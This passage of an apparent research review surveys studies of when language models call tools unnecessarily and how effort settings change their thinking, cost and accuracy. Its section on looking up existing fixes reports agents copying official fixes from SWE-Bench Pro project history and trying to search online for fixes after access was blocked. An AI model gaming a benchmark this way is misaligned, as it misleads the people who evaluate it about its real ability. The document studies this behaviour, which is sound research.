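The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict need from each open model's activations, and used searches on the questions with the highest predicted need. When searches were limited to 40% of questions, Gemma-3-27B's score on the paragraph task rose from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 0.77 to 0.79. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because they ranked all the questions first, while the models took the questions in order and could run out of searches.

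Predicting need can lower accuracy when the tool doesn't help. On the word problems, the network made Mistral-3.1-24B use the calculator more often, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%, because this model does worse with the calculator. Networks trained to predict utility would avoid such mistakes, but they were less reliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it.

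### A preference for calling

In a separate paper also titled *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked inside six models with one to nine billion parameters for the cause of unnecessary tool calls. They used When2Call, the test on which Esakkiraja and colleagues had predicted tool decisions before the model began thinking. The models made a call 92% to 99% of the time when one was warranted, but held back only 2% to 42% of the time when it was not.

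Here, unlike in the search experiments, holding back mostly means asking the user for missing details before calling the tool. In a typical case, the user asks for music on Spotify but doesn't name the song or the device. The model can't do the task without the tool, but it doesn't yet have the information it needs to call it.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features that were more active just before the model called a tool and others that were more active just before it asked the user. The difference between the average activity of the two groups is the margin, m. They then fitted

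chance of a call = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βm + β₀)))

When the two groups were equally active, the fitted chance that Qwen3.5-4B would call the tool was 89%. If only the balance between the groups mattered, β₀ would be zero and that chance would be 50%. All six models reached 50% only when the features for asking were more active than those for calling. The diffusion model would produce the same pattern if its running total started closer to one threshold than to the other.

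Equally active groups of features may not represent equal evidence, because one group could have higher values in general. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained in different ways, and the preference for calling a tool appeared in 34 of 36 cases. It also appeared with every other way they tried of calculating the margin. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular set-up, though it still depends on how "balanced" is defined.

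To test whether the preference causes unnecessary calls, they shifted the activations by just enough to cancel β₀. For comparison, they also tried a prompt that told the model to ask before acting when details were missing. Each cell gives accuracy when a call is warranted, then when it is not:

| Model | Unchanged | Preference cancelled | Told to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96% / 38% | 92% / 55% | 68% / 79% |
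| Ministral-3-8B | 92% / 42% | 90% / 46% | 36% / 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99% / 6% | 99% / 6% | 58% / 59% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 99% / 2% | 90% / 9% | 95% / 16% |

Cancelling the preference raised the overall accuracy of both Qwen3.5 models and both Ministral models by 0.8 to 5.1 points. It did not help Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B slightly worse overall. Most unnecessary calls remained in every model, so the measured preference explains only part of the problem.

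If a missed call does much more harm than a wasted one, it can be rational for a model to prefer calling when the evidence is evenly balanced, but this test counts both errors equally. Training on conversations can't be the only source of the preference, since Shi and colleagues also detected it in a version of Qwen3.5-4B from before that training.

### Not knowing and not acting on what is known

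A model might call a tool needlessly for two reasons. Its activations may contain no information about whether it could do the task alone, or they may contain the information without it affecting the decision. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a test to distinguish these explanations. It covers three kinds of situation:

| Question for the model | Easy example | Hard example |
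|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | A product of two numbers in the billions |
| Do I know this? | The capital of France | The year of an invented treaty |
| Can I carry out these steps reliably? | The output of a one-line program | The output of a program with dozens of steps |

Without tools, six models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones. When given tools, the models called them freely. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

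The researchers ran each model without tools on 900 training tasks and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. They fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the prompt. When given two random new tasks, one that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked the one that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time. Unlike the probes in Esakkiraja and colleagues' study, which predicted what the model would do, this probe predicts what the model should do.

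To act on the prediction, the software writes the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe finds no need, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins by stating that the model needs one. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The table shows results on 2,250 tasks:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
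|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

With the probe and steering sentences, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, though Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points. A prompt that described tools as expensive and told the models to use them sparingly reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The difference was greatest on hard tasks, where the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and the steering sentences lowered it by 0.8. The prompt discouraged calls on every kind of task, while the probe mostly removed calls on easier tasks.

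Qwen3-4B's own judgment was a poorer guide than the probe to when it needed a tool. When the researchers asked it whether it could solve each task without tools and chose the steering sentence from its answer, it scored 87.1% with about 0.76 calls per task. With the probe and the same number of calls, it scored 90.4%. The model's stated judgment therefore doesn't fully reflect the information in its activations about whether it needs a tool. Training the model on 6,000 examples of when to call a tool and when to answer directly didn't reduce its calls.

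It is less clear that the model "knows" in any stronger sense. An invented treaty or a huge number is visible in the prompt, and the probe may partly detect such signs of difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting it came fairly close to the original, with 82.2% accuracy against 84.8% for almost the same number of tool calls. However, the original probe also worked well among tasks of the same difficulty level, which supports the stronger claim. But Qwen3-4B's probe, applied without retraining to six sets of ordinary search questions, ranked pairs correctly only 67% to 80% of the time.

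### Overuse and underuse in the same test

A test made up only of unnecessary calls would favour a model that never uses tools. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, therefore included 310 tasks that require tools, 398 that don't and 368 that combine the two, such as naming the capital of France and giving today's weather there. They first asked each of 18 models which tools a task needed, without letting it use any. In a separate run, the model was free to act. Both scores compare the model's set of tools, X, with the correct set, T:

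score = number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set

An agent that needs only a weather service but also consults an encyclopedia scores 50%. If the task needs no tools, an agent that calls any tool scores zero.

| Model | Tools needed: judgment | Tools needed: action | None needed: judgment | None needed: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 81% | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 94% | 68% | 33% |
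| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 98% | 96% | 45% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 99% | 57% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98% | 97% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 56% | 41% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 97% | 33% | 17% |

A high score in the first column means little on its own, because a model that always names the available tools would get one and score zero in the third. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that judged both kinds of task reliably, but on 39% of the tasks that needed no tool, it judged correctly and then called one anyway. Qwen3-Max, which isn't in the table, more often failed to recognise that it needed no tool. On 75% of these tasks, it wrongly judged that it needed a tool and called one.

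Thinking made Qwen3-235B call tools more often whether or not a task needed one, which greatly reduced underuse but increased overuse. The change in its actions therefore looks more like a general increase in tool calls than an improvement in deciding when to make them. Its judgment did improve on tasks that needed no tool, from 8% to 25%.

Early work on reasoning agents focused more on underuse of tools. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues described agents that kept reasoning when they should have acted. Li and colleagues' results show this weakness in DeepSeek-R1, from the same year, which nearly always recognised the need for a tool but often failed to use the right ones. Most of the newer models in the table have the opposite problem. Reasoning can also displace action simply because the model fails to produce a valid call. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to reason first about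 whether it needed tools, it wrote that it would call one but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Li and colleagues' labels may count some useful tool calls as overuse. On tasks labelled as needing no tools, the four models that avoided tools most often passed only 59% to 61%, while the four that avoided them least often passed 83% to 96%. The supposedly unnecessary calls may have helped, or the language model that graded the results may have been more likely to pass answers backed by a tool. The labels are also the same for every model, although models differ in which tasks they need tools for. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the benchmark assigns need in advance and doesn't measure utility.

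### A tool call as a sample of evidence

A tool call resembles another toss in the test of the biased coin, where the tester uses resources to gather more evidence until the answer is clear enough. But a tool call can make the model less accurate if it handles the new evidence badly. For example, if the model has a 95% chance of being right alone but would adopt a search result that is right only 90% of the time, searching uses more resources and lowers its chance of being right by five percentage points.

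An ideal decision-maker would ignore the weaker source and waste only the resources used to get it. A language model can't be relied on to do this. For example, gpt-oss-120b wrote about football once the football pages were in its prompt.

Tool results also vary in how much evidence each one adds, unlike coin tosses. One calculator result can settle a question, while ten searches may return the same mistaken page. The model also writes the query, so the quality of the evidence depends partly on its skill. In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, choosing what to sample was the part that models did worse than people.

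Some tool calls change things instead of providing evidence. An agent might read a calendar to gather information, then make a call that books a meeting. If it sends an email or deletes a file by mistake, it may discover the error through further calls but be unable to undo it. The threshold for such an action should therefore depend on the harm it could do as well as the resources the call uses.

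## What the effort setting changes

A user has to choose an effort level before knowing how much work the task needs. Even afterward, a successful run doesn't show whether a lower level would also have succeeded.

### What providers say about the levels

Anthropic offers up to five levels, depending on the model. If the user doesn't choose one, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 run at medium and the other models at high. Anthropic describes the effect on thinking as follows:

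| Level | Thinking |
|---|---|
| low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks |
| medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple requests |
| high | On most requests that benefit from it |
| xhigh (extra high) | More often and deeper than at high |
| max | Most often and deepest, with no limit on length |

Even at the max effort setting, the model may skip thinking when it only has to process a tool result, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

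At lower effort levels, Claude models also make fewer tool calls and combine several operations into one. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. But the level barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so users who want shorter replies have to ask for them in the prompt.

The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. For example, Anthropic set the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises users to test them again. For Fable 5.2, it says that gains above the high level are uneven, and that max is often only slightly better than xhigh.

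OpenAI's effort setting has up to seven values, from none to max. OpenAI says that lower effort favours speed and higher effort favours more complete thinking. Google's Gemini models have a similar control called the thinking level. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) says that its lowest setting minimizes delay and cost.

The default level also differs between providers. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, sent requests without an effort level to three GPT-5.6 models, and all three reported medium as the level used. Moon also ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, five times with effort set to high and five times with no level set. Anthropic says that these requests produce identical behaviour because high is this model's default. However, the runs set to high cost 15% more on average (8.0 cents against 7.0), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded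 zero. The median costs were almost equal, so the gap came mostly from a few expensive runs. It may be due to chance or to an undocumented difference between the requests. Either way, a small difference in average cost is weak evidence that two effort levels differ.

### Whether the model thinks at all

The setting can change how often a model thinks as well as how long. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 5 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as a choice between loyalty and fairness at work. The model had to reply with a single letter. It answered each dilemma 40 times at each level, which makes 720 requests per level:

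| Effort | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with thinking | 0% | 0% | 3% | 11% | 22% |

The extra thinking hardly changed the model's choices. At every effort level, it gave its more common answer to a dilemma about 96% to 98% of the time on average. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether extra thinking improves accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the model thought for longer at higher levels when it did think.

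Factors other than the effort level also influence how often a model thinks. In a separate test at max effort, Won and colleagues used Korean prompts and explicitly switched on adaptive thinking. Opus 5 thought on 68% of requests, Claude Opus 4.8 on 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 83%.

### Success at different levels

Sun and colleagues' study, which also counted agents' checks, is the broadest comparison of effort levels. They ran eight models on AIME 2026 (30 competition problems, ten attempts each), GPQA Diamond (198 science questions, four attempts each), Terminal-Bench (89 tasks, one attempt each) and SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects (44 sampled tasks, one attempt each). Within each test, they changed only the effort and kept the tasks, prompts and agent software the same.

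On the mathematics and science questions, higher effort nearly always raised accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 72% at low to 97% at xhigh on AIME. The results on Terminal-Bench were less regular:

| Model | Thinking off | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% | – |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 61% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 74% | – |
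| GPT-5.6-sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 75% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | – | – | 72% | – | 72% |
| Inkling | 43% | 31% | 29% | 36% | – | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 78% | – | 81% | – | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65% | 56% | – | 64% | – | 70% |

With 89 tasks, each figure is uncertain by up to about ten points either way, so most differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance. Three models did better with thinking off than at low effort, possibly because an agent can still get the information it needs without thinking by running more commands.

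A model's total score can rise at a higher effort setting even when it loses individual tasks. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it gained 21 questions and lost five, meaning that it answered those five correctly at least once at low but never at medium. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it went from high to xhigh.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of these reversals are noise because they come from single runs. They also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. Chance can still produce many losses under this stricter rule. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each run at both levels, it will solve the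 task at least once at the lower level and never at the higher one 18% of the time. Since these reversals were only about as common as chance would predict, they don't establish that higher effort makes any particular task harder.

In some other tests, the highest level also didn't do best. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GAMEASG-BENCH*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash build 47 browser games and counted a game as a success only if it met every core requirement:

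| Effort | Successful games | Core checks passed | Thinking tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 7 | 72% | 37,699 |
| high | 19 | 83% | 138,232 |
| max | 18 | 87% | 189,210 |

A difference of one game between single runs means little. At max, the model used 37% more thinking tokens than at high and passed more of the individual checks, but the number of complete games didn't increase.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) tested whether models could write instructions for a team of agents, giving each agent only the information it needed. GPT-5.5 succeeded 63% of the time at medium effort and 53% at both low and high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did best at medium, and at high effort it gave agents irrelevant information more often. The test had only 30 scenarios, so the drop from medium to high could be due to chance in both models.

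### Costs when every level succeeds

In the eight-model study, the highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level, where the extra effort wasn't needed. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same change raised GPT-5.6-sol's cost from $0.27 to $1.24 per task.

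Much of the increase in agents' costs came from longer runs. On these SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, 1.9 times as many. Its input charges rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60, because the model rereads more history in longer runs.

For the same reason, switching thinking off can cost more than leaving it on. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it made an average of 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much with thinking off as at low effort, because the input for the extra calls cost far more than skipping the thinking saved.

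Sun and colleagues call a task easy if a model solves it at every effort level, and they consider the extra effort spent on such tasks unnecessary. This probably overstates the waste. On AIME, they counted a problem as solved at a given level if any of the model's ten attempts succeeded, so the model may have usually failed some of these problems at low effort and usually solved them at high effort. On the agent tasks, one success at low effort may also have been lucky. Higher effort could have made success more reliable in both cases, but Sun and colleagues would still have counted the extra effort as waste.

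### Looking up an existing fix

More effort can also change how an agent solves a task. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with each project's full history, which could include the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh.

In one task, GPT-5.6-sol with thinking off worked out the fix from the problem description and the code. At xhigh it did the same work, then found the official fix in the history, copied it over its own version and confirmed that the two files were identical. Both runs passed, but the first took 15 calls and cost $0.19, while the second took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

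Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up a fix online on 9% of tasks at low effort and 68% at xhigh, but the block stopped it. The table compares success at each model's lowest level with thinking on and at its highest level:

| Model | Fix available | Fix removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% → 84% | 48% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 57% → 73% | 50% → 61% |
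| GPT-5.6-sol | 61% → 77% | 59% → 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% → 80% | 57% → 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% → 70% | 55% → 43% |
| Inkling | 18% → 66% | 25% → 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% → 93% | 55% → 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% → 84% | 55% → 73% |

The average gain from higher effort was 26 points when the fix was available and 8 points when it wasn't. Much of the apparent improvement in programming probably came from better searching for the fix. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figures for individual models are rough. The scoring also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which is more likely to affect high-effort runs.

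### A ceiling or a multiplier

Researchers interpret the effort setting in two ways. If it is a ceiling, it limits how much the model can think but doesn't affect problems that need less than the limit. A sum that takes 300 tokens at low effort would also take 300 at high effort. If it is a multiplier, it scales the work on every task, so the same sum might take 1,200 tokens at high effort.

Hu and Wang's results suggest that the effort setting acts as a ceiling on thinking. When they compared the gpt-oss models with people, the models used almost the same average number of thinking tokens on arithmetic at low and high effort. The difference was somewhat larger on tasks that took more thinking. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the setting acts as a multiplier, because the agents in their study spent more at higher effort even on tasks they could solve at low effort.

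Neither a ceiling nor a fixed multiplier explains all the results. A ceiling can't explain why a model spends more on tasks it already solves with less, unless its thinking at low effort was running into the limit. The arithmetic results don't fit a fixed multiplier, and neither do GPT-5.6-sol's costs, which rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro.

A penalty per token that falls as effort rises, as in DeepSeek's training method, could produce both patterns. In the earlier worked example, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the preferred length by a factor of 3.2. For a sum that the model always gets wrong without thinking and almost always gets right after a few hundred tokens (a = 0.02 and s = 50 in the same formula), the same change in penalty raises the preferred length only from 300 tokens to 375, a factor of 1.25. Once the sum is done, further tokens help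 so little that even a small penalty outweighs their benefit. An agent working on a software project can nearly always find another file to read or test to run, so a smaller penalty can lead to much more work.

This is only a possible explanation, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models to follow effort levels. The two studies also used different models, and one measured thinking tokens while the other mainly measured cost. A better test would run the same models at every level on tasks ranging from simple sums to software projects, and count thinking tokens, calls and cost separately. If the setting is a multiplier, thinking should grow by the same factor on all tasks. If it is a ceiling, thinking should grow only on tasks that reach the limit. If it sets how much further thinking must help to be worth doing, the factor should depend on how quickly further thinking stops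 helping.

### Letting the model choose its level

Since no single level suits every task, Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose for themselves. They gave each model a task description and a list of the available levels, explained that more thinking takes more time and money, and told it to pick the lowest level at which it believed it could solve the task. The model had to choose before starting the task.

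The models' choices of effort level were not consistently better than random assignment. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, for instance, Kimi K3's choices had the same success rate as random assignment (79.5%) and cost 3.1% less.

The models made these choices at low effort, or at high effort for GLM-5.2, so more thinking might have improved the choices. But a task description may leave out what makes the task hard, such as a second bug that appears only after the agent fixes the first. Models' stated judgments can also be less accurate than predictions made from their activations, as in the experiments on tool calls. Lugoloobi and Russell's group saved money by using probes to assign effort to mathematics problems, so the poor result here doesn't mean that difficulty is unpredictable.

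### Starting low and escalating

Another approach is to try the lowest level first and start again at the highest only if the answer fails a check. Let p be the chance of success at the lowest level, and c₁ and c₂ the average costs of a run at the lowest and highest levels. The average cost is then about

c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂

Trying the lowest effort level first, and escalating to the highest only when it fails, costs less on average than always using the highest level if c₁ is less than p × c₂. Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs per task of the lowest and highest levels, and p is the share of tasks the lowest level solves. For example, if the lowest level solves 76% of tasks at 40% of the highest level's cost, escalation costs 40% + 24% = 64% as much as always using the highest level.

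Sun and colleagues calculated this policy's results from their recorded runs. The median saving across the eight models was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on SWE-Bench Pro with the fixes removed. On Terminal-Bench, four models saved 5% to 31%, but the other four cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash at 88% more. The figures in the example above are close to those for GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, but its actual saving was only 17%. The formula probably overestimates the saving because tasks that need a second run also tend to be longer and more expensive.

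Escalation never solved fewer tasks than the highest level alone, but this follows from the method. It keeps every success at the lowest level and adds every success at the highest, so it can't do worse. It also gets two attempts where the highest level gets one. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the DeepSWE runs to give every policy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows success rates and average costs per task:

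| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3%, $0.03 | 57%, $0.31 | 71%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 35%, $0.61 | 65%, $1.69 | 72%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60%, $1.69 | 77%, $3.80 | 80%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44%, $3.81 | 59%, $10.99 | 64%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53%, $4.78 | 58%, $5.50 | 62%, $6.14 |

(The highest level here is xhigh, or max for GLM-5.2, whose lowest level is high.)

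Two attempts at the highest effort level solved the most tasks, but escalation cost less for all five models and scored only three to five points lower for three of them. Escalation cut GPT-5.6-sol's cost by 37% and its score by three points. GPT-5.6-luna, which almost never solved these tasks at low effort, scored 14 points lower with escalation.

The researchers also calculated the savings with the user's waiting time included, valued at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the saving from escalation from 5% to 20% for GPT-5.6-terra but lowered it from 31% to 20% for Kimi K3. Both 20% figures assume that the user does nothing else while the model is writing.

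All of these results depend on a check that catches every failure. Suppose low effort solves 70% of tasks and high effort alone solves 80%. If high effort also solves half of the tasks that low effort fails, escalation with a perfect check solves 85%. If the check misses half of the failures, those tasks get no second attempt, and the success rate falls to 77.5%, below that of high effort alone. False alarms use extra compute because they start high-effort runs on tasks the model has already solved.

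Many everyday tasks lack the kind of check that benchmarks come with. An agent's own tests are an imperfect replacement because the agent can test for the wrong thing, as GPT-5.6-sol did on the dna-insert task. A second attempt also requires the software to undo the first, which isn't always possible.

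## Whether instructions, stakes and shared budgets change the amount of thinking

A user who can't change the effort setting can still write "think hard" or "this is very important" in the prompt. These phrases may change how much the model thinks, how often it is right, or only how the answer sounds. In people, instructions to be accurate mostly raised the threshold of evidence they needed before answering. A similar effect in a language model should increase both thinking tokens and accuracy.

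An answer's tone is a poor guide to how much thinking produced it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) described the same probability to seven models as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss, in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but most changes were in how uncertain the advice was, not direct reversals. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional details had no clear effect on decisions that followed set rules. It found no significant shift for DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini, although each estimate was uncertain by about ten points either way. A prompt that stresses importance could therefore make an answer sound more cautious without any extra thinking.

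### Steering with words

Anthropic says that guidance in the system prompt shifts Claude's "thinking threshold" for every request in the conversation. This threshold is how readily the model starts to think, whereas the diffusion model's threshold determines when to stop. Anthropic suggests reducing thinking by telling the model that thinking adds delay and that it should respond directly when in doubt. Developers can encourage thinking by stating in the prompt that the task involves multistep reasoning and asking the model to think carefully.

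Users can also steer how much a model thinks about a single message by adding "Please think hard before responding." or "Answer directly without deliberating." For example, an agent's software could ask for hard thinking when the agent makes a plan and for direct answers when it confirms routine steps. Anthropic recommends choosing an effort level first and adding such phrases only if the result still isn't right. But adding a phrase to the latest message lets the provider keep reusing its stored copy of the conversation history. If the user instead changes the effort level for the whole request partway through a conversation, the provider has to process the history again.

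The effect of instructions to think more or less can depend on their exact wording, and on Claude Haiku 5.5 the phrase that discourages thinking doesn't reliably reduce it. For that model, Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level for individual messages. It gives no figures for how well the phrases work on other models. It advises users to test a sample of their own requests with and without the instructions, and compare how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

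### Asking for more, less or a set amount

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of two such instructions on chemical reaction problems, at three stages of a model's training. One told the model to commit to its first answer and the other told it to think more. The accuracy changes are in percentage points, relative to the usual prompt:

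| Training stage | Commit: tokens | Commit: accuracy | Think more: tokens | Think more: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 451 | −1.0 | 651 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 432 | −0.8 | 608 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 437 | −0.5 | 612 | −0.4 |

The model used 40% to 44% more tokens when told to think more than when told to commit, yet its accuracy was nearly the same. At the first stage, both instructions lowered accuracy only because more answers came in a form the scoring software couldn't read. The result doesn't rule out a higher threshold, because if the model already thinks past the point where its accuracy levels off, a higher threshold will add tokens without improving accuracy.

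Asking for a set number of tokens works less well. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on grade-school mathematics when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the request increased thinking only 1.7-fold, and accuracy stayed flat. A formal thinking budget can have even less effect. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash budgets from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens on a search task, and the model typically used 600 to 850 regardless of the budget.

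Instructions to answer without reasoning have a clearer effect on accuracy. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched thinking off and checked whether models still reasoned in the visible reply. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 99.9% of open-ended questions. A strict instruction to give only the answer raised compliance from almost zero to about 40% of replies, averaged over five models, and lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. This pattern fits a lower threshold. Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable.

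An instruction may also fail because the model is stuck in a repeating loop. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models up to 32,000 tokens for each programming task. In more than half of their runs on the harder tests, some models used all the tokens on thinking and wrote no code. In 94% of all such failures, the thinking contained a long repeating loop. Prompts that encouraged shorter thinking greatly reduced these failures in some models but not in others, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Software that ended the thinking at a set point was more dependable, probably because it works even when the model is repeating itself.

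Text that contains no instruction can change the amount of thinking more than an instruction does. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B used an average of 8,003 thinking tokens on MATH-500 problems, but only 3,762 when the problems came with a long input. Huang and colleagues' instruction to stay within 500 tokens cut output by only 5%. An experiment that adds a long instruction therefore needs a control prompt of similar length.

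### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning may do harm when the right response is that nobody can know. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested this with 31 questions that have no determinable answer. Most were forecasts of one-off events, and others concerned invented things, such as a fictional scientific instrument. Each of these questions offered "cannot be determined" as an option, and only that option counted as correct. The 14 control questions, on simple arithmetic and probability, had definite answers.

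Seven models answered every question under five instructions, five times each, which makes 7,875 answers. The table shows the results for the undeterminable questions:

| Instruction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answer in one line with no other text | 77.1% |
| Think step by step, in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Think step by step, in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Consider several angles, in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
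| Think step by step, with no limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy was 12.7 points lower on average under the four instructions that asked for reasoning. On the control questions it was only 1.7 points lower, which may be due to chance. The drop came mainly from reasoning at all, since going from one line to three steps lowered accuracy by 10.6 points and going from three steps to fifteen lowered it by only another 2.1.

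Bogdan fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. It uses this formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × reasoning + β₂ × undeterminable + β₃ × reasoning × undeterminable + terms for the model and the question

Here "reasoning" is 1 if the instruction asks for reasoning and 0 if it asks for one line, and "undeterminable" is 1 for questions with no determinable answer. β₃ measures the extra harm from asking for reasoning on those questions, compared with the controls. The formula gives an estimated drop of 17.3 points on the undeterminable questions (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). The estimate is larger than the raw drop because it allows for differences between models and between questions.

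Separate estimates of β₃ for each model vary widely:

| Model | β₃ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −2.92 | −4.05 to −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.86 | −3.81 to −1.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.23 | −3.29 to −1.17 |
| GPT-4o | −0.89 | −2.15 to 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.80 | −2.09 to 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | includes zero |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.19 to 1.79 |

Only the Qwen models show a clear effect. Phi-3.5's figure is positive partly because its score on the control questions fell by more than 20 points, so it is weak evidence that reasoning helped the model recognise undeterminable questions. The average on the controls stayed flat despite this fall because two of the Qwen models improved on them.

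#### Why the assigned length matters

Comparing instructions can support a causal claim because Bogdan chose them before the model wrote anything, and every model answered the same questions under every instruction. The actual length of an answer is weaker evidence of cause, because the model determines it while answering and it may depend on how well the attempt is going.

Suppose a model is right 77% of the time when told to answer in one line. When told to use seven steps, it writes five steps in half of its attempts and nine in the other half. It is right in 50% of the five-step attempts and 80% of the nine-step ones, possibly because the longer attempts are the ones where it noticed that information was missing and explained what it was. Yet its average accuracy under the seven-step instruction is 65%, so asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by 12 points.

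Bogdan's data show a reversal of this kind. When the formula uses the number of steps the model wrote, β₃ is positive (0.42), as if longer reasoning helped on undeterminable questions. When it uses only the differences in length that the instructions caused, β₃ is negative again (−0.53).

#### What the drop means

The drop in accuracy on the undeterminable questions may reflect a greater readiness to commit to an answer rather than worse judgment. Any definite answer to these questions counts as wrong. If reasoning makes a model more willing to give a definite answer to any question, its accuracy will fall on these questions and stay the same on the controls, which require a definite answer. This bias would resemble the preference for calling tools. Some definite answers may also be reasonable, since a good forecaster can often name the most likely outcome of a one-off event.

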